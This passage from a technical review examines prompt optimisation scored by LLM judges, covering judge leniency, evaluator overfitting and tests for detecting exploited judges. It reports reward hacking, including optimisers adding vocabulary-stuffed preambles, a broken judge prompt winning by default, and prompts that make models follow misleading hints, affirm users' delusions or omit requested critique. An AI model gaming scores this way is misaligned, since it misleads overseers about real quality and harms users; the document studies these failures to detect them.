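Recalibration helps mainly when the marks themselves matter. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset from 100 essays with human marks and subtracted it, which lowered the average error on other essays from 191 to 160 points. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction and 10% after it, though 16% then wrongly passed. A constant offset affects a search only if the provider updates the judge partway through. The change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6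 lowered the average mark by 133 points, so a program that compared new marks with stored ones would have rejected good rewrites.

### A lenient and a strict judge on law exams

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), Elganayni, Chen and colleagues tested whether a judge's leniency affects which prompts an optimiser finds. They used open questions from *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark based on 340 law exams, mostly about Swiss law. Their optimiser, ProTeGi, uses a language model to criticise poor answers and edit the prompt to fix the faults. An answer counted as poor if the judge gave it a lower mark than the answer LEXam's original prompt had produced for the same question. After each of six rounds, the optimiser kept the prompt with the highest average mark on 240 validation questions.

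They ran the search separately with two judges, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, for each of four target models. Qwen was more lenient. Under the original prompt, its average marks out of 100 were 1.3 to 6.4 points higher than DeepSeek's. The table shows how many points the new prompts gained over the original on 2,541 test questions. "Qwen prompt" means the prompt found with Qwen as judge.

| Target model | Qwen prompt, marked by Qwen | DeepSeek prompt, marked by Qwen | Qwen prompt, marked by DeepSeek | DeepSeek prompt, marked by DeepSeek |
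|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 2.31 | 7.17 | 3.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.21 | 3.92 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 5.77 | 12.06 | 5.97 |
| Average | 5.73 | 3.07 | 6.66 | 4.22 |

Every prompt improved on the original under both judges. Elganayni and colleagues emphasise that, for all four models, transfer from the lenient judge to the strict one gave larger gains than transfer the other way. However, this compares gains measured by different judges, and the size of a gain depends on the judge. The same prompt for Qwen3-235B gained 6.74 points when Qwen judged it and 12.06 when DeepSeek did. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an improvement on twelve tasks measured 0.069 with the more lenient judge and 0.129 with a judge from another model family.

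Comparing the two sets of prompts under one judge at a time is safer, and the prompts from Qwen, the lenient judge, still come out ahead. With Qwen marking, they did better for all four models, by 2.7 points on average. With DeepSeek marking, they did better for three of the four, by 2.4 points on average.

Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. They argue that the lenient judge mostly criticised omissions, which led to flexible prompts, while the strict judge penalised unwanted content, which led to narrow prompts that overfitted to DeepSeek. For example, the Qwen search produced a prompt that tells gpt-oss-20b to identify the question type and then choose a suitable structure. The DeepSeek search produced one that tells Qwen3-32B how to treat the taxation of general partnerships.

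The other prompts fit this explanation less well. The DeepSeek search also gave gpt-oss-120b a general procedure that starts by identifying the type of question. The Qwen search gave Qwen3-32B specific advice about copyright, data protection and the duties of notaries.

The average gains don't show overfitting to DeepSeek either. If the DeepSeek prompts had overfitted to their own judge, they should have trailed the Qwen prompts by much less when DeepSeek did the marking. They trailed by almost the same amount under both judges, so the DeepSeek search may have found worse prompts. However, this average depends heavily on the gain of 12.06, and the prompts for Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b fit the overfitting explanation.

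Besides leniency, these two judges differ in size, training and possibly the quality of their criticism, any of which could also explain the result. Constant leniency can't have affected this search, because the program always compared marks from the same judge. Qwen3-32B also isn't lenient in general, since Sunkavalli found that it gave the Brazilian essays 55 points fewer than people did. Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient judge on those essays, marked English ones well below the human marks. *LEXam* compared the leniency of four other models, not these two.

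With only two judges and one run for each combination, the study can't separate the effect of leniency from that of the judges' other differences. Elganayni and colleagues advise optimising with lenient judges, but that advice needs a test in which one model grades under both lenient and strict instructions. They also searched for a prompt that would raise the lowest mark from an ensemble of judges, though only for Qwen3-32B. The resulting prompt raised that mark by 0.79 points. It gained 0.99 points from Qwen alone and lost 0.78 with DeepSeek.

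It's also unclear how much the legal quality improved. The researchers read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and better structured than before. But those questions are also more likely to be ones where the judge was too generous. All the improved answers were longer, and graders often favour length, as they do on AlpacaEval.

### Two failures in production

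Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes months of running prompt optimisers for contract review and code assessment. In the copied-vocabulary case mentioned earlier, the judge compared an agent's explanation of a contract defect with a human reviewer's. It gave too much weight to standard terms and once failed a correct explanation for lacking a particular phrase. The optimiser then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of such terms.

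Wahi concludes that the whole rise in the pass rate, from 23.1% to 80.0%, was camouflage, because the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The evidence for this is a little weaker than Wahi suggests, since precision in finding defects doesn't measure the quality of explanations. The original pass rate was probably also too low, because the judge failed some correct explanations for their wording. The two rates probably cover different sets of explanations, since the suites that used this kind of judge had 9 to 19 cases, and no single number of cases in that range can give both rates.

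In the other case, the optimiser rewrote the judge's own prompt to lower the average difference between the judge's 1-to-5 ratings of code and a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the expected fields, and the evaluation program silently entered a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught it.

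The flat 3 won because it was closer to the average reference rating than the judge's many 4s and 5s. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge orders the programs perfectly but has an average error of 1, while a flat 3 averages 0.5. Similarly, a constant 50% guess had a lower loss than the overconfident prompt A. In both cases, hedging towards the average improves the score, and recalibration removes the advantage. For example, subtracting one point from each of the lenient judge's ratings would reduce its error to zero.

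Rejecting unreadable replies would have prevented this failure, but it wouldn't stop a prompt that told the judge to give almost everything a 3, which would get about the same error. A judge doesn't have to be unusually bad to do worse than a constant score. In Sunkavalli's essay data, giving every essay the human average would produce a root-mean-square error of about 180 points, and seven of the twelve judges had larger errors than that before recalibration.

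Instructions to be less lenient didn't help Wahi's judge. Over four rounds of such changes, exact agreement with the reference ratings fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking for the explanation before the rating then raised agreement to 51.9%, but the judge still matched the reference on only three more of the 54 code repositories than it had at the start.

These are one practitioner's reports, based on single runs with one model family and test suites of 9 to 100 cases. A model produced the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 repositories, and the software is not public. The incidents show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

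### Prompts chosen by a judge and prompts chosen by accuracy

A judge can also compare two answers directly instead of marking each one, which cancels out constant leniency or severity. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, the judge compares the answers that two prompts produce for the same question, and the search picks the prompt that beats the most others. The researchers tested this against marking each answer from 1 to 5, using a judge to choose among 50 prompts for answering search queries. Direct comparison chose the better prompt in seven of eight tests.

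On 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, they then measured how much the judge's errors cost. From the same pools of candidates, they chose one prompt by the judge's comparisons and another by accuracy on labelled questions. Llama 3.3 70B both answered the questions and judged the answers. These are test accuracies for six of the tasks, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | No added instruction | Chosen by judge | Chosen by accuracy |
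|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying geometric shapes | 43.4% | 59.8% | 71.2% |
| Tracking five objects | 69.5% | 79.6% | 84.7% |
| Working out who is lying | 76.6% | 94.2% | 97.9% |
| Navigation | 86.9% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 73.9% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Spotting translation errors | 69.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |

On most of the 16 tasks, choosing by accuracy gave better results than the judge's choice, usually by less than four percentage points. The gap was largest on geometric shapes, at 11.4 points, but the judge's choice was still much better than no instruction. On logical deduction with seven objects and on translation errors, the judge's choice was slightly worse than no instruction. The comparison covers only the final choice, because the judge had already influenced which candidates the search generated.

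The judge did worst where it couldn't solve the problem itself. When two prompts led to different answers about geometric shapes, Llama chose the right one only 59% of the time, barely better than guessing, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it 87% of the time. On the task of working out who is lying, Llama was right 85% of the time and Claude 99%. With Claude as the judge, the method overtook the rival optimiser that had beaten it on geometric shapes.

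More comparisons did not make up for a weaker judge. In a test with 20 fixed prompts for geometric shapes, a perfect judge found the best prompt by the fourth round, while the prompt Llama favoured stayed around sixth to eighth place. Random errors should average out over many comparisons, so some of Llama's were probably consistent preferences. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes about which answer is right, but it can still prefer a particular style when both are correct. The method then asks the judge to compare the quality of the reasoning, which leaves more room for such preferences.

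## Tests that show whether a prompt exploited the judge

To find out why a judge's loss fell, a developer needs the starting prompt, the optimised prompt and some labelled questions, ideally ones that the search did not use. The first four tests below use only the probabilities that the judge gives to a fixed set of answers. Weng and colleagues tried all four on the wordings that included C3. The other tests need written answers, extra reference texts, other models or a careful reader.

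### Accuracy and AUROC beside the loss

The simplest test is to calculate the accuracy of the judge's most probable answers and the AUROC for both prompts, from the same probabilities used to compute the loss. If the loss fell while accuracy and AUROC stayed level or dropped, the judge has not improved at the task. This test would have caught C3, whose AUROC was below 0.5 on the images used for selection.

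If accuracy rises and AUROC stays the same, the prompt has probably removed a bias towards one answer, which is a real gain for anyone who uses the top answer. If AUROC rises and accuracy doesn't, the ranking has improved, which helps a filter with an adjustable threshold.

Another advantage of AUROC is that, unlike the loss, it doesn't depend on how common each answer is. For the model MiniCPM-V-4.5 on UnsafeBench, the average of all 15 wordings had a loss 0.034 nats lower than the wording selected by loss. Weng and colleagues then reweighted the same images so that 5% instead of 38% were unsafe. The model's probabilities stayed the same, but the selected wording now had the lower loss, by 0.037 nats.

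With more than two possible answers, people often use a different AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. If a prompt corrects only low-confidence errors, the remaining errors are the high-confidence ones, so this AUROC can fall while accuracy rises. That fall could be mistaken for a sign that the prompt exploited the judge.

An AUROC slightly below that of other prompts is weak evidence of exploitation. The wording selected by loss had a lower AUROC than the median wording on 10 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, but a wording picked at random would be below the median on about seven.

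### Recalibrating both prompts

If a gain came from changed confidence, most of it should disappear once both prompts have been recalibrated. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the labelled questions into five parts.
2. For each prompt, fit a temperature on four parts and apply it to the fifth. Rotate until every question has a probability from a function fitted without that question.
3. Compare the two prompts' losses before and after recalibration.

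According to Berta and colleagues, the loss after recalibration estimates the refinement loss, and the amount that recalibration removes estimates the calibration loss. In the earlier two-prompt example, prompt B's loss was 0.318 nats lower than prompt A's before recalibration and 0.111 nats higher after it, so recalibration removed the whole gain. A gain that shrank only from 0.30 to 0.25 nats would have come mostly from better separation of right and wrong answers.

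A test should recalibrate every prompt in the comparison, not just the winner. When Weng and colleagues recalibrated only the wording with the lowest raw loss, it beat the plain average of 15 wordings on at most six of the 14 combinations, whichever function they used. When they recalibrated all the wordings before choosing one, the chosen wording beat the average on 11.

The result can depend on which recalibration function the test uses. Berta and colleagues proved that temperature scaling removes all the calibration loss in a simple model with two equally common classes and normally distributed data. If one class is more common, the function also needs an offset, as in Platt scaling. Without the offset, the test counts any leftover bias towards one answer as refinement loss.

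An offset can cause a false alarm, though. The judge in the earlier example answers "yes" to everything but gives "yes" a higher probability when it is correct. A new prompt that removes this bias makes every answer right. Platt scaling does the same for the old prompt, so the test shows no gain, even though users of the unadjusted answers would benefit greatly. With temperature scaling, the test still shows the gain. Running the test with both functions therefore helps distinguish removing a bias from changing overall confidence.

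The test misses gains from style, because recalibration doesn't remove them.

### Splitting the loss between right and wrong answers

The part of the loss from wrong answers equals the share of wrong answers multiplied by their average loss. If this part falls but the share of wrong answers doesn't, the judge is still wrong at least as often, but its errors are less extreme.

C3 was an extreme case, but the same thing can happen between prompts that both work reasonably well. The table shows Weng and colleagues' figures for two other wordings on Qwen3-VL-8B. The last two rows are calculated from the other rows and the published shares of confident errors.

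| | A5 | B5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.352 | 1.716 |
| AUROC | 0.746 | 0.721 |
| Wrong answers | 29.5% | 30.9% |
| Loss from right answers | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| Loss from wrong answers | 2.323 | 1.668 |
| Average loss per wrong answer | 7.87 | 5.40 |
| Wrong answers with over 90% confidence, as a share of all images | 23.5% | 21.0% |

An optimiser comparing these two would choose B5 because its loss is 0.64 nats lower, although B5 gives slightly more wrong answers and ranks the images slightly less well. If the average loss per wrong answer had stayed the same, the extra errors would have raised the loss by 0.11 nats.

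Counting confident errors is a quick version of this test, but it would have missed the problem with C3 on Gemma, which shows up in the average loss per wrong answer.

A fall in that average is not suspicious by itself, because it also happens when a prompt corrects the judge's worst errors. In that case, the share of wrong answers falls too. Less extreme errors are also an improvement for a program that acts on the probabilities, even if the number of errors stays the same.

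### Comparing the loss with a constant prediction

A constant prediction uses the answer frequencies in the training data as its probabilities for every question. Its loss is the entropy of those frequencies, so computing it requires no model. For four equally common options, the loss is $\log 4$, or 1.386 nats. If the judge's loss under the optimised prompt is higher than the constant prediction's, the judge's probabilities are worse than ones that ignore the questions.

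Many usable prompts fail this test. Even the best of the 15 wordings, chosen with hindsight, had a higher loss than a constant 50% on eight of the 14 combinations. On Gemma, wording C2 had almost four times the loss of a constant 50% on the UnsafeBench training images, yet it had the highest AUROC of any wording. A failure is better treated as evidence that the loss is unreliable than as evidence that the prompt is bad, because it means miscalibration is large enough for differences in raw loss to be mostly differences in calibration.

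Passing a test doesn't prove much either, and a low calibration error proves even less. Always answering 40% gives an expected calibration error of 0.022 on UnsafeBench and 0.026 on HoliSafe-Bench, while averaging the answers from 15 wordings gives 0.109 and 0.163. A developer who looked only at this measure would choose the constant answer, even though it can't tell any two images apart.

The same comparison is useful for accuracy, with the most common answer as the constant. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists shortcuts that AI research agents have found, including always giving the most frequent answer to mathematics questions. It points out that such shortcuts also work on held-out questions, so testing on those would not expose them.

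### What 50 examples can show

PMPO trains on at most 50 examples, and a developer may have no more than that for testing. Suppose a new prompt lowers the judge's true accuracy from 80% to 70%, with 15% of all questions changing from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. On 50 questions, the measured drop has a standard error of about six percentage points, so chance could easily hide the true drop. A developer would need about 150 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

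AUROC is similarly noisy. With 20 unsafe and 30 safe images, a true value of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.07. A sample this size is usually enough to reveal a collapse like C3's, but not a drop of 0.05.

The raw loss of an overconfident judge is even noisier. Under prompt A in the two-prompt example, one more wrong answer among 50 raises the average loss by 0.09 nats, and the standard error is 0.26 nats. Recalibration reduces the standard error to about 0.08 nats because no single error has an extreme loss any more. Fitting the temperature also adds some noise, since 40 questions would contain only about eight errors.

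Comparing the prompts question by question removes some of the noise. Weng and colleagues did this with a paired bootstrap. They resampled the test examples with replacement 10,000 times, recalculated the difference between two methods each time, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. These ranges don't include the uncertainty about which prompt a search on other examples would have selected.

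*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* describes a search that rewrote two prompts using 24 validation tasks. On 500 tasks about other topics, the optimised prompts raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. The paper attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. The researchers measured each prompt's contribution on 200 held-out tasks because results from the 24 were too noisy.

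### Checking the answers that the models write

The most direct test is to have the target model answer new questions under the original and optimised prompts, with the same settings, and mark the answers. An exact check is best where the task allows one. Otherwise, people can mark the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. If the judge is a different model, it should answer the questions too. If neither model's answers improved, the fall in loss did not reflect better answers. If only the judge's answers improved, the improvement did not transfer to the target model.

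Researchers who study prompt optimisation routinely mark written answers, but mostly to compare methods. Comparing loss and accuracy for every prompt that a search accepts would be more informative, because it would show when the two began to diverge.

This test is necessary even when the judge's probabilities look good. Weng and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's first-token probabilities and its written answers can disagree, and that the written answers are more stable when the question is reworded.

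If answers are marked strictly on format, a prompt that only teaches the expected format will appear to improve reasoning. In the PMPO experiments, Zhao and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with the reference and told it to treat "A", "(A)" and "A." as the same. In a bracket-completion task, it also had to accept the whole sequence when the reference gave only the missing part. Strict marking is right, however, when another program has to read the answers, because the format is then part of the task.

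A grading judge can also mark the answers, but its errors can produce a false pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that, in the copied-vocabulary case, the rise to 80.0% looked the same on the scoreboard as a real improvement. Tuning the judge on a few cases does not reliably fix such errors. In the same project, one judge came to fit the ten cases used to tune it rather than human judgement in general. Anyone using a grading judge for this test should therefore compare its marks with people's on cases not used in the search or the tuning.

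### Scoring wrong answers in the same style

For long reference answers, a developer can check whether a prompt also lowers the loss on wrong answers that look like the references. This test is a proposal based on how style affects the loss.

Each question needs a wrong answer with the same length, layout and phrasing as the reference. One way to make it is to change a step in the reference solution and carry the error through to the result. If a model wrote the references, its incorrect solutions would also be suitable. The judge then scores both answers under both prompts. Suppose these are the average losses per token:

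| | Starting prompt | Optimised prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.54 | −0.16 |
| Margin | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

The optimiser uses only the first row, where the loss fell by a quarter. But the loss on wrong answers fell by slightly more in absolute terms, so the margin between right and wrong answers shrank. For a right and a wrong answer with these average losses and 100 tokens each, the right one is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one under the starting prompt, but only about 8,100 times as probable under the optimised prompt. The optimised prompt has made this kind of text more predictable without helping the judge to recognise correct solutions. If the loss on wrong answers had stayed at 0.70, the margin would have grown to 0.25, which would have been good evidence of a real improvement.

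The test can miss exploitation if the wrong answers differ in style from the references. A prompt that describes the references' style then lowers the loss on the right answers only, so the margin grows even if the prompt contains no information about the task. If the search used pairs of right and wrong answers, as PMPO can, the test also needs new wrong answers, because the search has already widened the margin on the old ones.

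A prompt that makes the judge more confident overall also tends to widen the margin, and one that makes it more cautious tends to narrow the margin, which could cause a false alarm. It also helps to report how often the right answer has the lower loss, because this share depends less on overall confidence. If the share is close to 100% under both prompts, the wrong answers are too easy to spot and the test needs harder ones.

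An easier version of the test reuses the existing reference answers. The developer pairs each one with a question from a different example and measures the loss again. If the new prompt lowers the loss on these mismatched pairs as much as on the real ones, the gain probably came from style. Mismatched answers are obviously wrong, though, so this version gives little evidence of whether the judge can detect a subtle error in a solution.

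*EST-PRM* (2026) uses the reverse approach on process reward models, which score each step of a solution. It keeps the final answer's correctness fixed, varies the structure of the reasoning, and checks whether the scores change. A developer could test a likelihood judge in the same way by rewriting the reference answers in another style without changing their content. If the optimised prompt lowers the loss on the original versions but not on the rewritten ones, its gain depends on the original phrasing.

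### Trying models that took no part in the search

If a prompt exploits something specific to one judge, other models should benefit less from it. To test this, the developer gives both prompts to several models that the search did not use and compares the accuracy of their answers. Comparing their losses is less useful, because a more predictable style can lower the loss on every model.

Zhao and colleagues tested PMPO in this way. They optimised a prompt on each of five models for Navigate, a task about whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. They then tried every prompt on every model. Each row of the table shows one model's accuracy, and each column shows the model that PMPO used to find the prompt.

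| Model answering | Prompt from Qwen2.5-0.5B | Prompt from DeepSeek-1.5B | Prompt from Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt from Qwen2.5-14B | Prompt from Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.0% | 56.8% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 61.2% | 77.2% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8% | 79.2% | 80.0% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 94.8% | 89.6% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
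| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.2% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 97.2% | 98.0% |

The figures only partly support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that prompts consistently perform best on the model that produced them. Three of the five models did best with their own prompt, but for the two larger Qwen models, that prompt beat the next best by one question and two questions out of 250. Qwen2.5-0.5B did equally well with its own prompt and the one from Qwen2.5-32B. Llama-3.1-8B got 13 more questions right with the prompt from Qwen2.5-14B than with its own, and 15 more with the one from Qwen2.5-32B. Either difference alone could be due to chance.

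Llama's own search may have found a worse prompt because Llama, which both writes and scores the candidates, never wrote one as good as the larger models' prompts. Another possible reason is that its loss was a poor guide to which prompts were good. Measuring Llama's loss under the Qwen prompts could separate these explanations. If the loss is lower than under Llama's own prompt, its search never produced a prompt as good. If the loss is higher even though the accuracy is better, Llama's loss ranked the prompts wrongly. The PMPO paper doesn't report these losses.

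The table also leaves out each model's score with the starting prompt. Without those scores, a low score with the optimised prompt could mean that the prompt made the model worse, or that it helped less than it helped the model that produced it.

A prompt can fail to transfer even if it did not exploit the judge, since a small model may be unable to follow long instructions that work well on a large one. DeepSeek-1.5B, for example, dropped from 77.2% with its own prompt to 58.4% with the one from Qwen2.5-32B. A prompt that did exploit the judge can also transfer successfully if the other models are closely related to the judge and share its weaknesses.

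When the task has no exact answers, other models can grade the answers instead, as in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*. In that study, people also compared the two methods' answers to questions on which the scores differed, where human marking is most informative. Each judge model should mark the same stored answers from both prompts, so that only the judge changes. In legal experiments by Elganayni and colleagues, the measured size of a gain depended heavily on which judge did the marking.

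### Reading the prompt

An optimised prompt is ordinary text, so a person can read it and look for instructions that serve the score instead of the task. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested how often such instructions are visible. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule. They built three tasks with deliberate flaws:

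- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the model scores only if it gives that answer.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, users ask whether a delusional idea is true. The model scores by agreeing with users who trust AI too much and by responding sensibly to sceptical ones.
- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases and then has to criticise its own solution. A grading judge reads the criticism too, so leaving it out raises the score.

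The optimiser, GEPA, used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus to rewrite prompts for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. For comparison, the researchers also trained the smaller model directly on the same scores. GPT-5 then read either the optimised prompt or the trained model's written reasoning and judged whether the text described the hack. On a sample of these and similar judgements, the automatic judges agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

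When a prompt caused frequent hacking, its wording usually made this clear. One prompt described the model as an answering engine built to maximise a reward that favours consistency over accuracy, and it led to hacking on 94% of the questions where hacking was possible. Explicit references to the hacks were less common in the trained models' reasoning.

How often GPT-5 found the hack depended on how the search worked. In three of the four versions of GEPA, the researchers had told the optimiser to look for hacks. In Word Chain, GPT-5 found the hack in the prompt for 93% of the hacked answers from these three versions. For plain GEPA the figure was 32%, although only one plain run hacked often enough to count. GPT-5 found the hack in the trained models' reasoning for 1% of their hacked answers.

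The next table shows how reliable the reader's warnings were. A prompt counts as harmful if it caused hacking in at least 40% of possible cases, and as mostly harmless if it did so in at most 20%.

| | Flagged prompts that were harmful | Mostly harmless prompts that were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 85% | 30 of 56 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 78% | 2 of 47 |
| Word Chain | 87% | 2 of 39 |

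Most of the false alarms in Hinted MMLU came from prompts that contained an instruction to hack. The model often failed to follow that instruction, which contradicted what users had told it.

GPT-5 had a description of the hack, which a developer often won't have. In a related experiment, Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro remove the hacking instructions from the prompts, using either a specific description of the hack or only a general definition of hacking. The two worked about equally well on Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy. On Word Chain, the specific description lowered the hacking rate from 47% to 25%, while the general definition lowered it only to 43%. With the general definition, Gemini didn't object to instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it hadn't seen that users ask for critique. Whoever reads the prompt should therefore also have the full task and the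 scoring rule.

Some prompts caused hacking less openly. One told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another required every chain to have exactly three words and no weak links. When the model couldn't satisfy both rules, it used a weak link without saying that the link was weak. A prompt may also leave out a fault because the model already has it. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so the optimised prompts didn't have to discourage self-criticism.

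Long prompts are easier to check after shortening. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly propose parts to delete and measured the score each time. They could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the hacks stayed just as visible. PMPO's masking could support a similar check, though nobody appears to have tried it. PMPO already measures how the loss changes when each part of the prompt is masked, and a developer could also measure the change in accuracy. A part that lowers the loss but doesn't raise accuracy would be worth examining.

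Reading the prompt has a more basic limit for likelihood judges, because a prompt can change a judge's confidence without explicitly instructing the model to write something different. All three hacks require the model to write something different, so their prompts usually ask for it explicitly. C3, however, reads much like the wordings that worked well. A careful reader might notice that it doesn't mention the image, but would have no reason to expect an AUROC below 0.5.

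### Checking that a test works

A developer can find out whether a test detects a problem by creating the problem on purpose. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) did this for measures of user simulators, programs that play the user when developers test an AI agent. The researchers planted known defects in the simulators and checked whether the scores fell. One measure, based on the distribution of conversational acts, gave the undamaged version the better score in 99% of comparisons for one defect. For another defect, in which the simulator favoured particular agents, that figure was only 13%, so the measure usually gave the damaged version the better score.

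The same idea would work for prompts. A developer could add a line that only describes the layout of the reference answers, or one that only tells the judge to be less certain, and run each test on the altered prompt. If a test shows a real gain from the layout line, it can't detect exploitation of style on that task.

### An order of use by cost

The tests that need the least computation reuse probabilities from the search. Weng and colleagues used about 55 hours of GPU time to compute their probabilities for seven models, 15 wordings and two benchmarks, and the analysis afterwards needed negligible computation.

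| Order | Test | Extra model runs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the prompt | None | Tried on reward hacking |
| 2 | Accuracy, AUROC, split of the loss, constant prediction | None | Tried |
| 3 | Recalibrate both prompts | None | Tried |
| 4 | Score mismatched, wrong or rewritten answers | One pass per answer and prompt | Proposed |
| 5 | Mark the target's written answers | Full answers under both prompts | Tried |
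| 6 | Mark answers from models outside the search | Full answers from each model | Tried |

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the first three steps would probably catch most large failures. For worked solutions, steps 2 and 3 don't apply to the text as a whole, so a developer can go straight from reading the prompt to step 4. Step 5 is worth doing before any prompt goes into use, because it measures what users will get. Human marking costs the most, but a developer can limit it to answers on which the other tests give conflicting results.

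*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* describes running audits during a search so that the evaluator improves along the way. The quick tests suit this well because they can stop a bad prompt before later rounds build on it. But once a test helps decide which prompts are kept, the search can exploit that test's errors too. At least one test, preferably the marking of written answers, should be held back until the search has finished.

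## Averaging several judges and changing the objective

If a prompt wins a search because one judge overrates it, a judge with different weaknesses may rate it lower. GMPO therefore selects prompts by the average loss of three judges. But averaging can remove only the errors that the judges don't share, and a prompt can affect several judges' confidence or style expectations in the same way. Other remedies change the objective that the search optimises.

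### How GMPO combines three judges

The judges in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues are gpt-oss-20B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, open models from three different companies. The search runs for ten rounds:

1. The program cuts the current prompt into pieces of 16 tokens and estimates how much each one matters. It doesn't mask them one at a time, as PMPO does. It calculates how quickly the loss would change if a piece's numerical representation moved towards that of a blank token, which takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole prompt.
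2. The program picks the three training examples with the worst combined score. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes three new prompts after seeing the current prompt, its most influential pieces, the example and the reference answer.
3. Each judge computes its average loss under every candidate prompt.
4. The program standardises the losses, averages them over the judges and keeps the prompt with the lowest result.

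For a judge $m$ and a prompt $P$, the standardised loss and the final score are

$$z_m(P) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_m(P) - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}, \qquad J(P) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3} z_m(P)$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of that judge's losses over the round's candidates. Subtracting $\mu_m$ shifts every candidate's score equally, so it can't affect the choice. Dividing by $\sigma_m$ can, because it gives more weight to judges whose losses vary less. Without it, a judge whose losses vary by whole nats would outvote two whose losses vary by tenths, perhaps only because it is more overconfident.

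Standardising removes these differences in scale but doesn't change each judge's ranking of the candidates. If a prompt has the lowest loss on a judge because it made that judge more cautious, it still ranks first on that judge.

Standardising can also magnify noise. In this example, judge X barely distinguishes three prompts:

| | Judge X | Judge Y | Plain average | Standardised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
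| Prompt 1 | 0.500 | 0.70 | 0.600 | −0.61 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.502 | 0.60 | 0.551 | 0.00 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.501 | 0.80 | 0.651 | 0.61 |

Prompt 2 beats prompt 1 by 0.1 nats on judge Y and loses by 0.002 on judge X. The plain average favours prompt 2, but standardising divides each judge's losses by their standard deviation, which stretches X's tiny differences to the same size as Y's, and prompt 1 wins. The risk of such a reversal is greatest when the rewrites in a round are nearly alike. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) omits a similar division when training a model on an evaluator's scores, because it introduces a bias that depends on each question's difficulty.

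### Ablation and transfer results

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of GMPO one at a time. These are Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracies over two sets of mathematics problems and five groups of BIG-Bench Hard tasks:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 84.22% |
| Without standardising | 84.01% |
| One judge | 83.61% |
| Without estimating which pieces matter | 82.95% |
| Random selection among the rewrites | 81.33% |

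Replacing random selection with one judge's loss gained 2.28 points, and adding the other two judges gained only 0.61 more. With all three judges, GMPO beat PMPO's 83.00% average in the same paper by 1.22 points. Half of that lead came from the two extra judges, so GMPO was already ahead with one.

The paper calls the single judge a "self-judge", which evidently means Qwen2.5-14B, the target model. The prompt therefore didn't have to transfer to another model, so the 0.61 points are weak evidence of how much three judges would help when a single judge differs from the target. Evaluator overfitting should be most harmful in that case.

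The difference could also be due to chance. Its sampling error is roughly 0.7 points if we treat the two results as independent, though a question-by-question comparison would probably give a smaller error. Zhao and colleagues give standard errors only for AlpacaEval and report no repeated searches, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The finished prompts were also given to two other models without further optimisation. OPRO and TextGrad are rival optimisers that also use a language model to revise prompts.

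| Prompt | Qwen2.5-14B | gpt-4.1-nano | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instruction | 79.33% | 81.70% | 71.26% |
| OPRO | 80.65% | 75.32% | 72.85% |
| TextGrad | 80.01% | 83.56% | 65.90% |
| GMPO | 84.22% | 86.30% | 74.53% |

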